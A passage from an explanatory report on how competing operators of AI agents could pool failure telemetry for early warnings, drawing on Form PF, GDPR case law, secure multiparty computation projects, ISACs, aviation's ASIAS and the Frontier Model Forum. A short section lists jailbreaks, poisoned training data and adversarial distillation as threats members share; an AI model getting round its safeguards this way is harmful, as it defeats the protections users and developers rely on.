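A third party that keeps its records can also answer questions nobody foresaw. If a researcher proposes a better warning statistic next year, the third party can test it on past incidents. This matters because the operators can't know in advance which statistic will work on agents. However, keeping records for this purpose conflicts with deleting them after 60 days.

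A sensible compromise would be to use a third party first and cryptography later. The operators could give an independent team several months of old records, with customers' names removed, to agree on definitions, choose a statistic and set a threshold. They could then compute that statistic every hour from secret shares, and send the team raw records only for the hours around an alarm. This trial carries a limited risk, since old records can still be commercially valuable.

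### A regulator with a legal right to the data

A regulator can compel every operator to take part, and it can act on what it finds. The closest American example is Form PF, a confidential report that advisers to hedge funds and other private funds file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress required such reporting in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 because regulators could not see how much risk private funds were collectively building up during the financial crisis. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission adopted the form in 2011. Advisers report their funds' size, borrowing, main types of investment and largest counterparties, and under the 2011 rules the largest hedge fund advisers did so every quarter. In 2018 the SEC fined thirteen advisers $75,000 each for repeatedly failing to file.

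Hedge funds' filings closely resemble operators' telemetry. Each fund knows its own positions, the danger may come from many funds holding similar ones, and no fund wants its rivals to see what it holds. The SEC publishes only aggregate statistics, but other agencies can study the detailed data. Economists at the Federal Reserve and the Treasury's Office of Financial Research later used the filings to examine how hedge funds sold US government bonds in March 2020, although nobody had designed the form with that episode in mind.

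However, Form PF is far too slow to serve as a model for hourly warnings. Even the urgent reports the SEC added in 2023, for events such as extraordinary losses, can be filed up to 72 hours after the event.

A more basic objection is that the agency receiving the data may also investigate the companies that supply it, and the data can reach other parts of government. Dodd-Frank allows the SEC to share Form PF filings with other federal agencies for purposes within their jurisdiction, and bars it from withholding them from Congress. Records of AI agents would be even more sensitive, since they can show what an operator's customers were doing and when. Companies may therefore object to a regulator being able to look up individual customers, even if they accept it counting failures.

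Public-records requests are a separate concern. Congress exempted Form PF filings from the Freedom of Information Act. Without such a provision, operators would have to rely on the act's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and argue about it request by request. State and city agencies are subject to other public-records laws. As described earlier, Seattle's assurances gave Lyft little protection under Washington's law, so the exemption has to be in the statute rather than in a letter from the agency.

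Government computers can also be hacked. In 2016 hackers got into the SEC's system for company filings and stole earnings announcements, which traders used before publication. A regulator could avoid holding most of this material if the law required operators to submit only secret shares or agreed summaries, and let the regulator demand the underlying records after an alarm.

### When shares and summaries are personal data

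The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people. A's total of 40 thousand failures is information about a company, so the GDPR doesn't cover it. But operators compute such figures from records about users, and they may send pieces of those records to a server or a third party, so it matters whether data can be personal for the sender but not for the recipient.

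On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on whether coded data sent to a third party are still personal data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the people concerned. The court held in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot undo the coding or identify anyone by other means. But the duty to inform people arises when the data are collected, so it depends on whether the sender can identify them. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte even if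 Deloitte could not identify them.

The case concerned the parallel regulation for EU institutions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, applies the ruling to the GDPR in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft adds an important distinction for pooling. If a recipient processes data on someone else's behalf, the EDPB judges whether the data is personal from the point of view of whoever gives the instructions. An agency that analyses a shop's customer records for the shop is handling personal data if the shop can identify the customers. If a research institute receives coded patient records from a hospital and decides for itself what to do with them, the EDPB considers whether the institute can identify the patients.

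Tighter control by the operators, as in the safeguards above, therefore makes it more likely that data-protection law applies to the records. A third party that runs only the queries the operators have agreed looks like the shop's agency, so coded logs would remain personal data in its hands. A third party free to choose its own questions looks more like the research institute, and might hold the same logs outside the GDPR. Most operators should still prefer the control, and accept that the third party needs a data-processing contract and the security measures that the GDPR requires.

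The same reasoning applies to secret shares, although the EU authorities have said little about them. *Multi-Party Computation in the GDPR* (Helminger and Rechberger, 2022) found little research on the subject. Suppose every agent session sends its own report, split between servers X and Y. X sees only random numbers, but if it works on the operators' instructions, its shares are probably personal data, because the operator can identify the user. If X is independent, whether its shares are personal data depends on whether it is reasonably likely to obtain Y's. The EDPB treats collusion and cooperation between organisations as relevant to that likelihood. A contract forbidding the servers to combine their data would help, but the legal blog Inside Privacy reports that participants at an EDPB event in December 2025 doubted that contracts were enough without audits and regular reassessment.

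Shares of an hourly count are much easier to deal with. If operator A adds up 40,000 failures from thousands of users before splitting the total, both the total and its shares will normally be anonymous for everyone.

A summary is not automatically anonymous, though. The law firm Freshfields cites an example from the EDPB's draft in which a company publishes a payroll total of €550,000 for six engineers. Someone who knows that five of them earn a combined €480,000 can work out the sixth's salary by subtraction. E's count could similarly reveal information about a self-employed developer who caused most of its failures. Adding user-level noise and capping the number of failures counted per user would largely prevent this.

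Data-protection law also applies to the computation itself, even when its output is anonymous. Each operator processes personal data when it counts failures in its users' records, and it needs a legal basis for doing so. AEPD's *Privacy by Design*, the Spanish authority's guide to additive secret sharing, describes a similar case in which three companies want a joint study of their sector, and it still calls for data-protection measures and governance alongside the cryptography. The EDPB notes that a company can be jointly responsible for processing even if it never has access to the data. If the five operators together decide what to compute from user-level reports and how, B may share responsibility for processing reports about E's users that it will never see.

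The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR so that whether data counts as personal depends on who holds it. In February 2026 EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged legislators to reject the change, arguing that it departed from the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. A compromise text that circulated among member states on 21 May 2026 dropped the change, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). If the final law also omits it, operators will still have to apply the Court's ruling to each recipient separately.

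## Encrypted statistics that competitors have already computed

Companies have used secure multiparty computation to analyze payrolls and security losses that they would not show one another. Apple and Google, rivals in phone software, jointly set up a system that split data from phones between servers and produced daily statistics. But none of these projects gave a handful of dominant companies frequent figures about their own operations. A Swiss system for internet traffic comes closest to a shared warning statistic, but its designers tested it on recorded traffic rather than in live use by competitors.

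### Losses from cyberattacks

MIT's SCRAM platform (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), which de Castro, Lo and colleagues introduced in *SCRAM* (2020), estimates which security failures cost companies the most. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, seven large companies, averaging 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue, contributed encrypted data on 50 incidents. The researchers used a standard list of nearly 200 security measures to see which missing measures could have prevented the incidents. Three kinds of failure each led to total losses of more than $1 million: failing to stop malware, allowing communication through unauthorised ports, and managing security logs badly.

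The result for ports was surprising because all seven companies said they blocked unauthorised ports. Daniel Weitzner, one of the researchers, took it as evidence that even well-understood defences can fail. Some companies may also have overstated their defences, but the researchers could not open any individual company's records to check.

SCRAM computes on the encrypted figures, and every company must then use its own secret key to help decrypt the result. Each company can therefore veto publication, which is reassuring in an occasional study but would be a weakness in an hourly alarm, because an outage at operator A could stop the other four from reading the alarm when they most needed it. A threshold scheme would avoid this by letting any four of the five decrypt the result.

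In 2020 the team hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies, enough to put a dollar figure on the risk of a particular defence failing. Having few participants also weakens privacy. Magrefty's 2024 thesis *Advancing SCRAM*, supervised partly by two of SCRAM's designers, showed that the platform's published results reveal sensitive information about individual companies. Magrefty used linear programming, which can find the lowest and highest values a hidden figure could have, given everything published. If those values are close together, the figure is no longer secret.

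Magrefty found existing privacy methods inadequate for such small datasets and proposed two others. In the first, companies convert a number into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a loss exceeded $1 million, and sometimes give a false answer at random. The second groups similar values into clusters and publishes a summary of each.

Neither false answers nor clustering looks promising for operators as few and as unequal as A to E. At the 27% rate of false answers that ε = 1 requires, the group's estimate of how many of the five true answers were "yes" would typically be off by about two. With clustering, A's 40 thousand failures might be the only figure in its cluster.

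### Payrolls in Boston

Employers in the same city compete for staff, so they have reason to keep their pay figures secret from one another. Since 2015, Boston University has helped the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the mayor's office, measure the gender wage gap from employers' payrolls.

Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains the method, which resembles the arithmetic of servers X and Y. The university holds each employer's disguised pay totals by demographic group, and an independent third party holds the random numbers that disguise them.

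The figures for 2016 to 2021 come from the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*, and those for 2025 from Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026).

| Year | Employers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 69 | 112,600 |
| 2017 | 114 | 166,000 |
| 2021 | 134 | 156,000 |
| 2025 | 101 | 125,000 |

The 2025 data cover about 11% of employees in the area, compared with roughly 14% in 2021 according to the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *BWWC 2021 Annual Report Data* (2021). By 2023, more than 250 employers had signed the council's pledge to contribute data, according to Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023). Many of them evidently did not contribute in 2025, so even a trusted organiser with a decade of experience cannot count on everyone who promises data to supply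 it.

In 2025 women earned 12 cents less than men for every dollar men earned, compared with 21 cents less in 2023. The gap between white employees and employees of color widened from 27 to 31 cents. Men's average performance pay had fallen by 40%, but Neha Gondal, the sociologist who presented the results, said the data did not show why men's wages had declined. The participating employers also change between rounds, which may account for part of any change in the gap.

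Massachusetts is extending the approach to the whole state. A law signed in 2024 requires employers with at least 100 employees to submit wage data, and the state chose Boston University to build the platform for publishing the totals. Work on the wage reports was still under way in mid-2025. Compulsory reporting should reduce the gaps in participation.

The university also says that outsiders such as sociologists will be able to query the data for broad trends. This is more useful than a fixed report but riskier, because someone who chooses the queries can compare overlapping totals and perhaps isolate one employer's figures, unless the platform limits the queries.

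### Internet traffic

Burkhart, Strasser and colleagues, in *SEPIA* (2010), came much closer to what the five operators need. Their software lets separate networks combine traffic statistics every five minutes and check the combined figures for anomalies. Each network sends secret shares of its figures to a few computing nodes, which some of the networks or outside organisations can run. Each network's figures stay hidden unless a majority of the nodes pool their shares.

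The running times below are for up to 25 networks and nine nodes. The last column gives the researchers' estimate of how many networks the system could handle before it fell behind.

| Task for each five-minute window | Time | Estimated maximum number of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Add 21 measures of traffic volume | Under 1.6 s | Not estimated |
| Add counts for 65,535 ports | Under 1.5 min | 140 |
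| Measure how evenly traffic is spread across ports | Under 1.5 min | 110 |
| Count the distinct networks that traffic came from | Under 1.5 min | 75 |
| Match 30 security events from each network | Under 3.5 min | 30 to 100 |

The team measured these times on a local network of ordinary workstations from the 2000s. With 10 networks and five nodes, the distinct count took 25 seconds there, 37 seconds on machines around the world, and 110 seconds when some of those machines had slower processors. Five operators could easily meet a five-minute deadline today.

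However, SEPIA is fast because it runs thousands of operations in parallel, which a single hourly alarm does not need. To compare two hidden 32-bit numbers, it uses 74 successive rounds of messages. An earlier method uses 15 rounds but does more than ten times as many multiplications. At 100 milliseconds a round, SEPIA would take about 7 seconds and the earlier method about 1.5.

SEPIA's measure of how evenly traffic is spread, called *entropy*, could reveal a problem that a total would miss. In the version Burkhart and colleagues tested, it equals one minus the chance that two randomly chosen items fall in the same category. Suppose shopping agents spread their purchases evenly over ten sellers. Two random purchases then have a 10% chance of going to the same seller, so the entropy is 0.9. If one seller's share rises to 80% and the other nine split the rest equally, the entropy falls to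 0.36, even though the total number of purchases has not changed. The nodes can compute this without revealing any seller's count, but the protocol reveals the total.

The event-matching protocol would also be useful to operators. It reveals an event, such as an attack from a particular address, only if enough networks report it and their combined count is high enough. Five operators could use it to identify an outside service that was failing for at least three of them. The protocol also blocks duplicate reports, since a participant could otherwise submit an event twice to learn whether even one rival had seen it. The published version shows everyone which networks reported the event, a feature rival operators would probably want to remove.

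To test whether pooling helps, Burkhart and colleagues used 11 days of traffic from the 17 largest customers of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. The traffic was from August 2007, when the calling service Skype failed after a Windows update caused many computers to restart. The Skype programs on those computers then searched for machines that could connect them, which set off two days of heavy scanning. AI agents that all retried after a faulty update could cause a similar surge. The researchers learned each series' normal range from the first four days, then flagged any window more than three standard deviations from the mean.

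For the average organisation, 65.6% of the anomalous windows showed up only in the combined traffic, 20.3% in both the combined traffic and its own, and 14.1% only in its own. This supports pooling less than it appears to, because an anomaly absent from one organisation's traffic may have been obvious in another's. The figures do not measure how often *every* organisation's own records looked normal.

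The result on timing is more persuasive. Six organisations would have learned of the Skype problem between 1.2 and 23.4 hours before it appeared in their own traffic. The organisation with the longest lead was also among the worst affected. The problem reached organisations at different times because their computers updated and restarted on different schedules, so the early notice was of a problem that had already begun elsewhere. The result does not show whether rising variance or autocorrelation would warn of an approaching tipping point.

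The combined figures also produced a false alarm for one organisation, which had banned Skype and had no anomalies of its own. Two others found, by comparison with the combined figures, that the surge was far stronger on their networks than on average. They could then have discovered from their own records that they were hosting machines that relayed Skype connections for other users.

SWITCH already had all the traffic records, so this test did not require competitors to trust one another. Burkhart and colleagues released their software and began working with a systems-management company to build similar methods into a commercial product, but the published results come from recorded and artificial data.

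### Phone statistics from Apple and Google

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google built a system that alerted people whose phones had been near the phone of someone who later tested positive. Health authorities needed to know how well it was working, but the companies had promised not to track individuals. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes how they applied Prio's two-server method to data from users who agreed to take part. In the United States, five organisations ran the servers.

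| Job | Organisation |
|---|---|
| Check that reports came from real phones and remove identifying details | Apple for iPhones, Google for Android phones |
| Add up one set of shares | Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit |
| Add up the other set | National Cancer Institute, a US government agency |
| Combine the two subtotals and show them to health authorities | MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government |

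Neither phone company could read the reports it forwarded, and only the health authority received the results, which it could choose to share. The servers could produce new totals daily. According to *Supporting Pandemic Response using GAEN and ENPA* (Hankus, 2023), the Linux Foundation for Public Health paid for ISRG's server.

Each phone added noise by flipping every yes-or-no answer with a probability of about one in 3,000. That alone protects a phone only weakly, with an ε of 8. The protection grows when many phones report, because nobody can tell which report came from which phone. With 100,000 phones, ε falls to about 0.84, with an allowance (δ) of one in 100,000, and the typical error in a total is only about six. With 10,000 phones and the same δ, ε is still about 8. Five companies are far too few to benefit.

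Aas and Gran (2021) reported in *ISRG Prio Services for Preserving Privacy in COVID-19 EN Apps* that by June 2021 the system was running in eleven states and Washington, D.C., and ISRG had processed more than two billion measurements. By 2023, Hankus counted 61.9 billion data points from 16 US and five foreign jurisdictions. Apple and Google shut down exposure notifications on 18 September 2023, according to Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications*.

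ISRG engineer Tim Geoghegan (2022) explains in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* that the project's two adding servers ran on different companies' clouds, Amazon's and Google's, so that nobody could reassemble the reports from one place. A program could need four separate exchanges of credentials to read a file on the other cloud, and a mistake in any of them might undermine the privacy that the cryptography provided.

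Testing was harder still because a full test required at least three organisations with no common release process, and encryption made corrupted intermediate results look like valid ones. The engineers also had to build versions of the phone software with the noise turned off so that they could predict the right answer. Rival operators would need a similar test system with invented data before they relied on an alarm.

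ISRG used this experience to develop its Divvi Up service and contribute to the IETF protocols. The project shows that competitors can cooperate on private statistics when outside bodies hold the secret shares. But the private data belonged to phone users, and Apple and Google did not have to reveal failure rates, customer numbers or anything else about their own businesses.

### Banks' exposure to shared risks

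A few years after the 2008 financial crisis, Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2012) showed in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* how financial institutions could pool confidential data to compute variances, correlations and measures of market concentration without disclosing their holdings. Andrew Lo later helped to design SCRAM.

In a longer 2011 draft, Abbe and colleagues illustrated the method with the total real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, using public quarterly figures from 1986 to 2010. The protocol hides each bank's figure with a mask, and the masks cancel in the total. The researchers argued that banks might therefore agree to publish such totals without the usual delay.

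Any two of the three banks could find the third's loans by subtraction, so the draft goes too far in claiming that nobody could reverse-engineer the published measures to learn about an individual bank.

Abbe and colleagues also predicted that a group of banks using such methods would gain "widespread acceptance and adoption in short order". Staff of the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research and the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland cited the proposal in a paper written with academics, *Cryptography and the Economics of Supervisory Information* (Flood, Katz and colleagues, 2013). The paper suggested using such methods to publish indexes based on confidential data and to compute international statistics without collecting the underlying records in one place, but it expressed the writers' own views, not official policy.

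No regulator or group of banks appears to have adopted the method for monitoring risk across the financial system. *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026) describes joint risk measures that banks could compute this way without revealing their portfolios. One likely reason for the slow progress is that US regulators have less need for cryptography because they can demand confidential data directly, as they do from hedge funds through Form PF.

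Banks have shown more interest in using encrypted computation against money laundering. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) describes a project in which researchers and two Dutch banks searched both banks' data for money laundering without sharing customer records. Progress still seems slow. *Closing the intelligence gap with information sharing partnerships*, a blog post from Roseman Labs, which sells the technology, proposes trials of three to five months, with international networks of banks in 2027 and beyond.

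### How close these cases come to an hourly warning

The projects that handled real data computed a few statistics that the organisers had defined in advance. Universities, non-profits or public bodies did much of the organising and ran at least some of the servers. Five operators could do the same by agreeing on what counts as a failed task, choosing one or two statistics and recruiting a university to run server Y.

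Rival operators would find it harder to produce frequent results from a small group. SCRAM had about the right number of companies, but it analysed past incidents, and Magrefty found that SCRAM's results revealed too much. Boston's employers report every two years, and in 2025 the average employer accounted for only 1% of the employees, so subtracting one total from another reveals little about most employers. Apple and Google's system could produce totals every day, but it protected individual phones in a very large population.

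No published project appears to have computed statistics continuously, at the speed of automated systems, from the business secrets of a few dominant rivals. Among newer projects, the Massachusetts platform will include more employers but will not run faster, and Google's enclave systems analyse data from one company's users.

The operators could repeat the Skype test on their own data without publishing any current figures. Each would keep its telemetry from a past incident, and the group would feed it through the protocol as if it were arriving live. They would learn whether the pooled statistic moved before any single operator's figures did, how many false alarms it raised in the weeks before the incident, and how much late or missing reports delayed the result.

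## Information-sharing centers in cybersecurity, aviation and AI

Rival companies have exchanged security and safety information for decades, through permanent bodies with staff, contracts and rules about who may see what. Most of these exchanges concern particular events, but the five operators want a figure they can update every hour.

Suppose operator A discovers that a payment service has begun sending replies that make agents retry endlessly. A can tell its rivals the service's address and the error to look for. Security staff call such a message an *indicator*, a specific sign of a known problem. B can block the service within minutes, even if C, D and E never share anything. If one operator withholds an indicator, the others know a little less. An hourly total of failures, however, will be wrong unless all five operators report their counts, including those with nothing unusual to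 report, and count failures in the same way.

| Body | What members supply | Does it pool continuous statistics? |
|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing centers (ISACs) | Indicators and reports of attacks | Not normally |
| ASIAS, the US aviation program | Routine flight data and safety reports | Yes, but not in real time |
| Frontier Model Forum | Weaknesses of AI models, threats to them and their dangerous capabilities | No |

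### How banks warn one another

In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which dealt with attacks on systems the United States depends on, such as banking, power and telecommunications. Because private companies owned most of these systems, the directive encouraged them to create an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, to gather reports of threats, remove identifying details and pass on the results. The directive described a single center but left its design to the companies. Industries built separate centers instead, and financial firms opened the first, FS-ISAC, in 1999.

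The daily work of such a center is fairly simple. Suppose a bank's security team finds an email that installs password-stealing software.

1. The team enters the sender's address, a digital fingerprint of the software and a short description on a secure website. It chooses whether to attach the bank's name.
2. The center's analysts remove anything that would identify the bank or its customers, unless the bank has agreed to be named. They compare the report with others they have received.
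3. The bank or the analysts mark the report to show how far it may travel.
4. The center sends an alert to members. Many also receive the indicators in a standard machine-readable format, so their systems can block the address automatically.

For the third step, most centers use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams around the world have adopted.

| Label | Who may see the information |
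|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, and the organisation's clients if they need it |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

Five operators could mark an hourly alarm Amber+Strict, which would keep it from customers and the press. But B's sales staff could still use the alarm to decide when to approach A's customers, so the operators would need a separate rule on how recipients may use the information.

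FS-ISAC is a non-profit funded mainly by membership fees, which rise with the size of the institution. Members elect its board, which consists largely of senior staff from financial firms. The US government neither owns nor runs FS-ISAC. Denise Anderson, who heads the healthcare center, says in Health-ISAC's *ISAC chief on CISA security rollbacks* that ISACs have long operated independently of the federal government. She adds that the center for election systems, which depended on federal money, has lost its funding.

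Fees are therefore the safer source of income for a permanent body. But A's fees could give it more influence over a pool of five than any one member gets from its fees at FS-ISAC, which has thousands of members.

### Few suppliers, many readers

ISACs publish little about who contributes to them. Better figures exist for Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created in 2016. Companies, government agencies and ISACs use it to exchange indicators automatically as they find them. The collections of indicators a participant receives depend on which agreement it has signed, and CISA needs a company's consent before telling other federal agencies that the company supplied an indicator.

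The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, has reviewed the service every two years. These annual figures come from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, and include a small number of recommended defences as well as indicators.

| Year | Items shared (millions) | Participants |
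|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 105 |

Sharing fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped taking part. The Record reports that the agency left because of unspecified security concerns. The recovery in 2024 also depended on one contributor, a commercial security platform that joined that March and began passing on indicators from its own customers. It supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection, more than 4 million in each. Without its contributions, the total for 2024 would have been below 2.3 million.

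The more than one hundred other participants together supplied only 11% of the open collection. The inspector general does not say how many contributed nothing, but most evidently use the service mainly to receive information. One reason may be that participants have little incentive to contribute, since they get the same indicators whether or not they supply any. Many may also have few indicators to offer, because a small company's security team is rarely the first to discover an attack.

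Volume is a poor measure of value. DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that participation had grown in 2019 and 2020 but that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. For the 2025 review, the office asked 135 participants for their views on AIS, and only ten replied, all private organisations. Those it interviewed found the service useful, but people who no longer pay attention to a service are less likely to answer questions about it.

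AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. The inspector general blamed the fall in membership partly on inadequate efforts to recruit new participants. Recruiting more may be good for AIS, where each newcomer can only add to what the others know. But changes in membership also make the totals hard to interpret, as they would in the operators' pool. The number of items shared through AIS rose nearly tenfold in 2024, which does not show that attacks rose as much.

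### Airlines that share their flight data

US airlines share much more than banks do. In the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), competing airlines supply records of ordinary flights as well as reports of things that went wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, pays for the program. MITRE, the non-profit that combined the subtotals in Apple and Google's system, holds and analyzes the data. Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* dates the program's launch to 2007.

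The most detailed records come from onboard equipment that logs measurements such as speed, altitude and engine settings throughout each flight. Airlines collect these records under a voluntary safety program. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also submit written reports of mistakes and near misses. MITRE adds public data on traffic and weather.

According to ASIAS, analysts combine the sources into a "flight story". If a pilot reports an unexpectedly steep descent, for example, the flight recorder shows how steep it was and the radar data show which other aircraft were nearby. An indicator-sharing service cannot do this, because it receives only events that somebody has already recognised as dangerous. Records of ordinary flights also let analysts calculate how often warnings occur. This matters because ten warnings on one approach path might be alarming in a thousand landings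 but not in a million. MITRE removes identifying details, such as the names in safety reports.

An earlier NASA prototype kept the flight data on a server at each airline and let analysts query all the servers together, an approach now called federated analytics. Under ASIAS, airlines instead trust MITRE with their records, much as the five operators would trust an independent body with theirs.

A board of government and industry representatives decides what MITRE may study and for what purposes it may use the airlines' data. MITRE must keep each airline's data confidential. The rules also prohibit using the data to punish an airline or to compare named airlines. An airline may see its own results beside the combined figure for the industry, so it can learn whether it has a problem but not which airlines are doing better.

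The ban on comparisons has a commercial purpose as well as a safety one. If travellers or investors could see airlines ranked by near misses, an airline could improve its position by reporting fewer of them. The ban on punishment addresses a similar fear, that airlines would report less if the regulator could penalize them for what they disclosed. Both rules also keep useful information from people whose job is safety. As late as 2013, the FAA's own inspectors had only limited access to the program's findings.

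Participation has held up much better than in AIS. In *No Turning Back* (Rosenkrans, 2011), the FAA credits strong support from airlines for the program's progress. By about 2018, the participants included 47 airlines, 88 business aircraft operators and 12 universities (Mark, *NBAA Encourages Members to Participate in Safety Data Sharing*). The NBAA, which represents business aviation, says MITRE's role as a trusted third party reassures operators with privacy concerns.

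### What pooled flight data revealed

The best-known example concerns terrain warnings around San Francisco Bay. Airliners carry equipment that alerts the crew if the aircraft seems too close to the ground. Each airline saw only occasional alerts there and could easily blame a crew's handling or an oversensitive instrument. The combined data showed that alerts from several airlines clustered over the same high ground. The routes and altitudes that air traffic control was using caused the alerts. The FAA changed them, which no airline could have done by itself.

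A single airline might miss such a hazard because it sees too few alerts. Suppose a badly designed route sets off one alert in every 5,000 approaches, and ten airlines each fly it 1,000 times a year. Each airline would see an average of one alert every five years. An analyst with data from all ten would see an average of two a year at the same place, which would be a reason to investigate.

This supports pooling data on rare events, but failed tasks are common, and the five operators need one another's data mainly to see whether their failures rise and fall together. The NBAA gives both reasons for sharing flight data: many operators have too little of their own, and some risks affect several operators at once. The San Francisco case fits both reasons, but it does not show that variance or correlation can predict a failure.

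Aviation Week credits ASIAS with 19 safety improvements by the time of its article. McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* goes further and attributes the safety record of US airspace largely to ASIAS, but McCollum was writing for MITRE, which runs the program. Better aircraft, training and navigation also made flying safer over the same years, so ASIAS's contribution is hard to isolate.

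Having the data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it either. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then counted 15,214 times since October 2021 that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there. The FAA had the information but had not recognised the danger. An operators' pool would need to make someone responsible for responding to each alarm and give them the authority to demand an explanation.

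ASIAS is the closest of these bodies to what the operators want, because it computes rates and trends from a steady supply of routine records. But it is far slower than they need. Finding a dangerous route can take months and still be worthwhile because the route will be there next year, whereas a cascade of retries among agents might be over in an hour. ASIAS also depends on people who can read the airlines' records, which carries all the risks of a trusted third party. The operators could borrow its rules on punishment and comparison while using secret shares for the hourly calculation.

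### What AI developers share

Leading American AI developers have their own industry-funded body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its executive director told Congress in June 2026 that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). All six had joined the voluntary sharing agreement that members signed in March 2025.

The agreement covers three kinds of information, for which Frontier Model Forum gives examples.

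| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), poisoned training data |
| Threats | Groups trying to break into or manipulate models, technical signs of their activity |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, autonomous behaviour |

An hourly count of failed tasks does not fit easily into any of these. If A traced a surge in failures to a malicious message spreading between agents, it could report the message as a threat or a vulnerability. But A would have to find the cause first, and a warning statistic should change before anyone knows the cause.

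The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security weaknesses and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop test data for prompts that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum considers the results promising and says they led to real improvements in security. However, its updates do not give the number of items shared or each member's contribution, so outsiders cannot tell whether one company supplies most of the information, as happened in AIS.

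The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

- *Information sharing* goes on all the time, in every direction, and helps participants learn from one another.
- *Incident reporting* means telling an authority about a specific event, usually because a law requires it.
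- *Incident response* is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it.

Pooling telemetry is a form of information sharing, since it is continuous and every operator both gives and receives data. It differs from other forms in that figures are sent every hour without anyone deciding whether each is worth sending. The brief recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and early signals that are not serious enough for a formal report, which would include a warning statistic. It also cautions that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. The five operators should therefore agree with regulators beforehand on whether an alarm counts as an incident. Otherwise, each operator would have a reason to prefer a threshold so high that the alarm would rarely sound.

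The Forum's rules on how members use shared information are also worth copying. Members may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, strengthening safeguards or detecting misuse. The Traffic Light Protocol has no such restriction. The restriction matters even more for telemetry, because a sales team could make much better use of a rival's failure count than of a rival's jailbreak.

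### Signs of copying, and who is outside

In April 2026 the Forum's work moved closer to usage data. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The technique is common and legitimate, but the companies object when a competitor uses it on their models on a large scale without permission. Meserole told Congress that a copy can acquire the original model's abilities without its safeguards.

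A developer that needs millions of answers could collect them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through thousands of accounts. Each company would see only part of the activity, some of which might look like ordinary use. If OpenAI identified a group of suspicious accounts, it could give Anthropic and Google network addresses or prompt patterns to look for. The companies would still be sharing only indicators, and the public reports do not mention a joint running count. But the reported cooperation shows that competitors will exchange information derived from their own traffic when they face a common threat.

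The threat in this case is partly commercial. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) links the cooperation to rivalry with Chinese companies that are seeking more customers abroad. Each of the three companies loses something if a competitor copies its model. Instability across a population of agents would harm a wider group, including people who aren't customers of any of these companies, so the companies may have less reason to pay for detecting it.

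The Forum's membership is another limit. As of June 2026 it did not include Grok's developer xAI, the French developer Mistral, or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Many companies that run agents, or whose platforms agents use, do not develop leading models. In February the Forum announced plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on those plans. Chinese developers seem unlikely to join, because their American rivals use the Forum to detect copying by Chinese companies.

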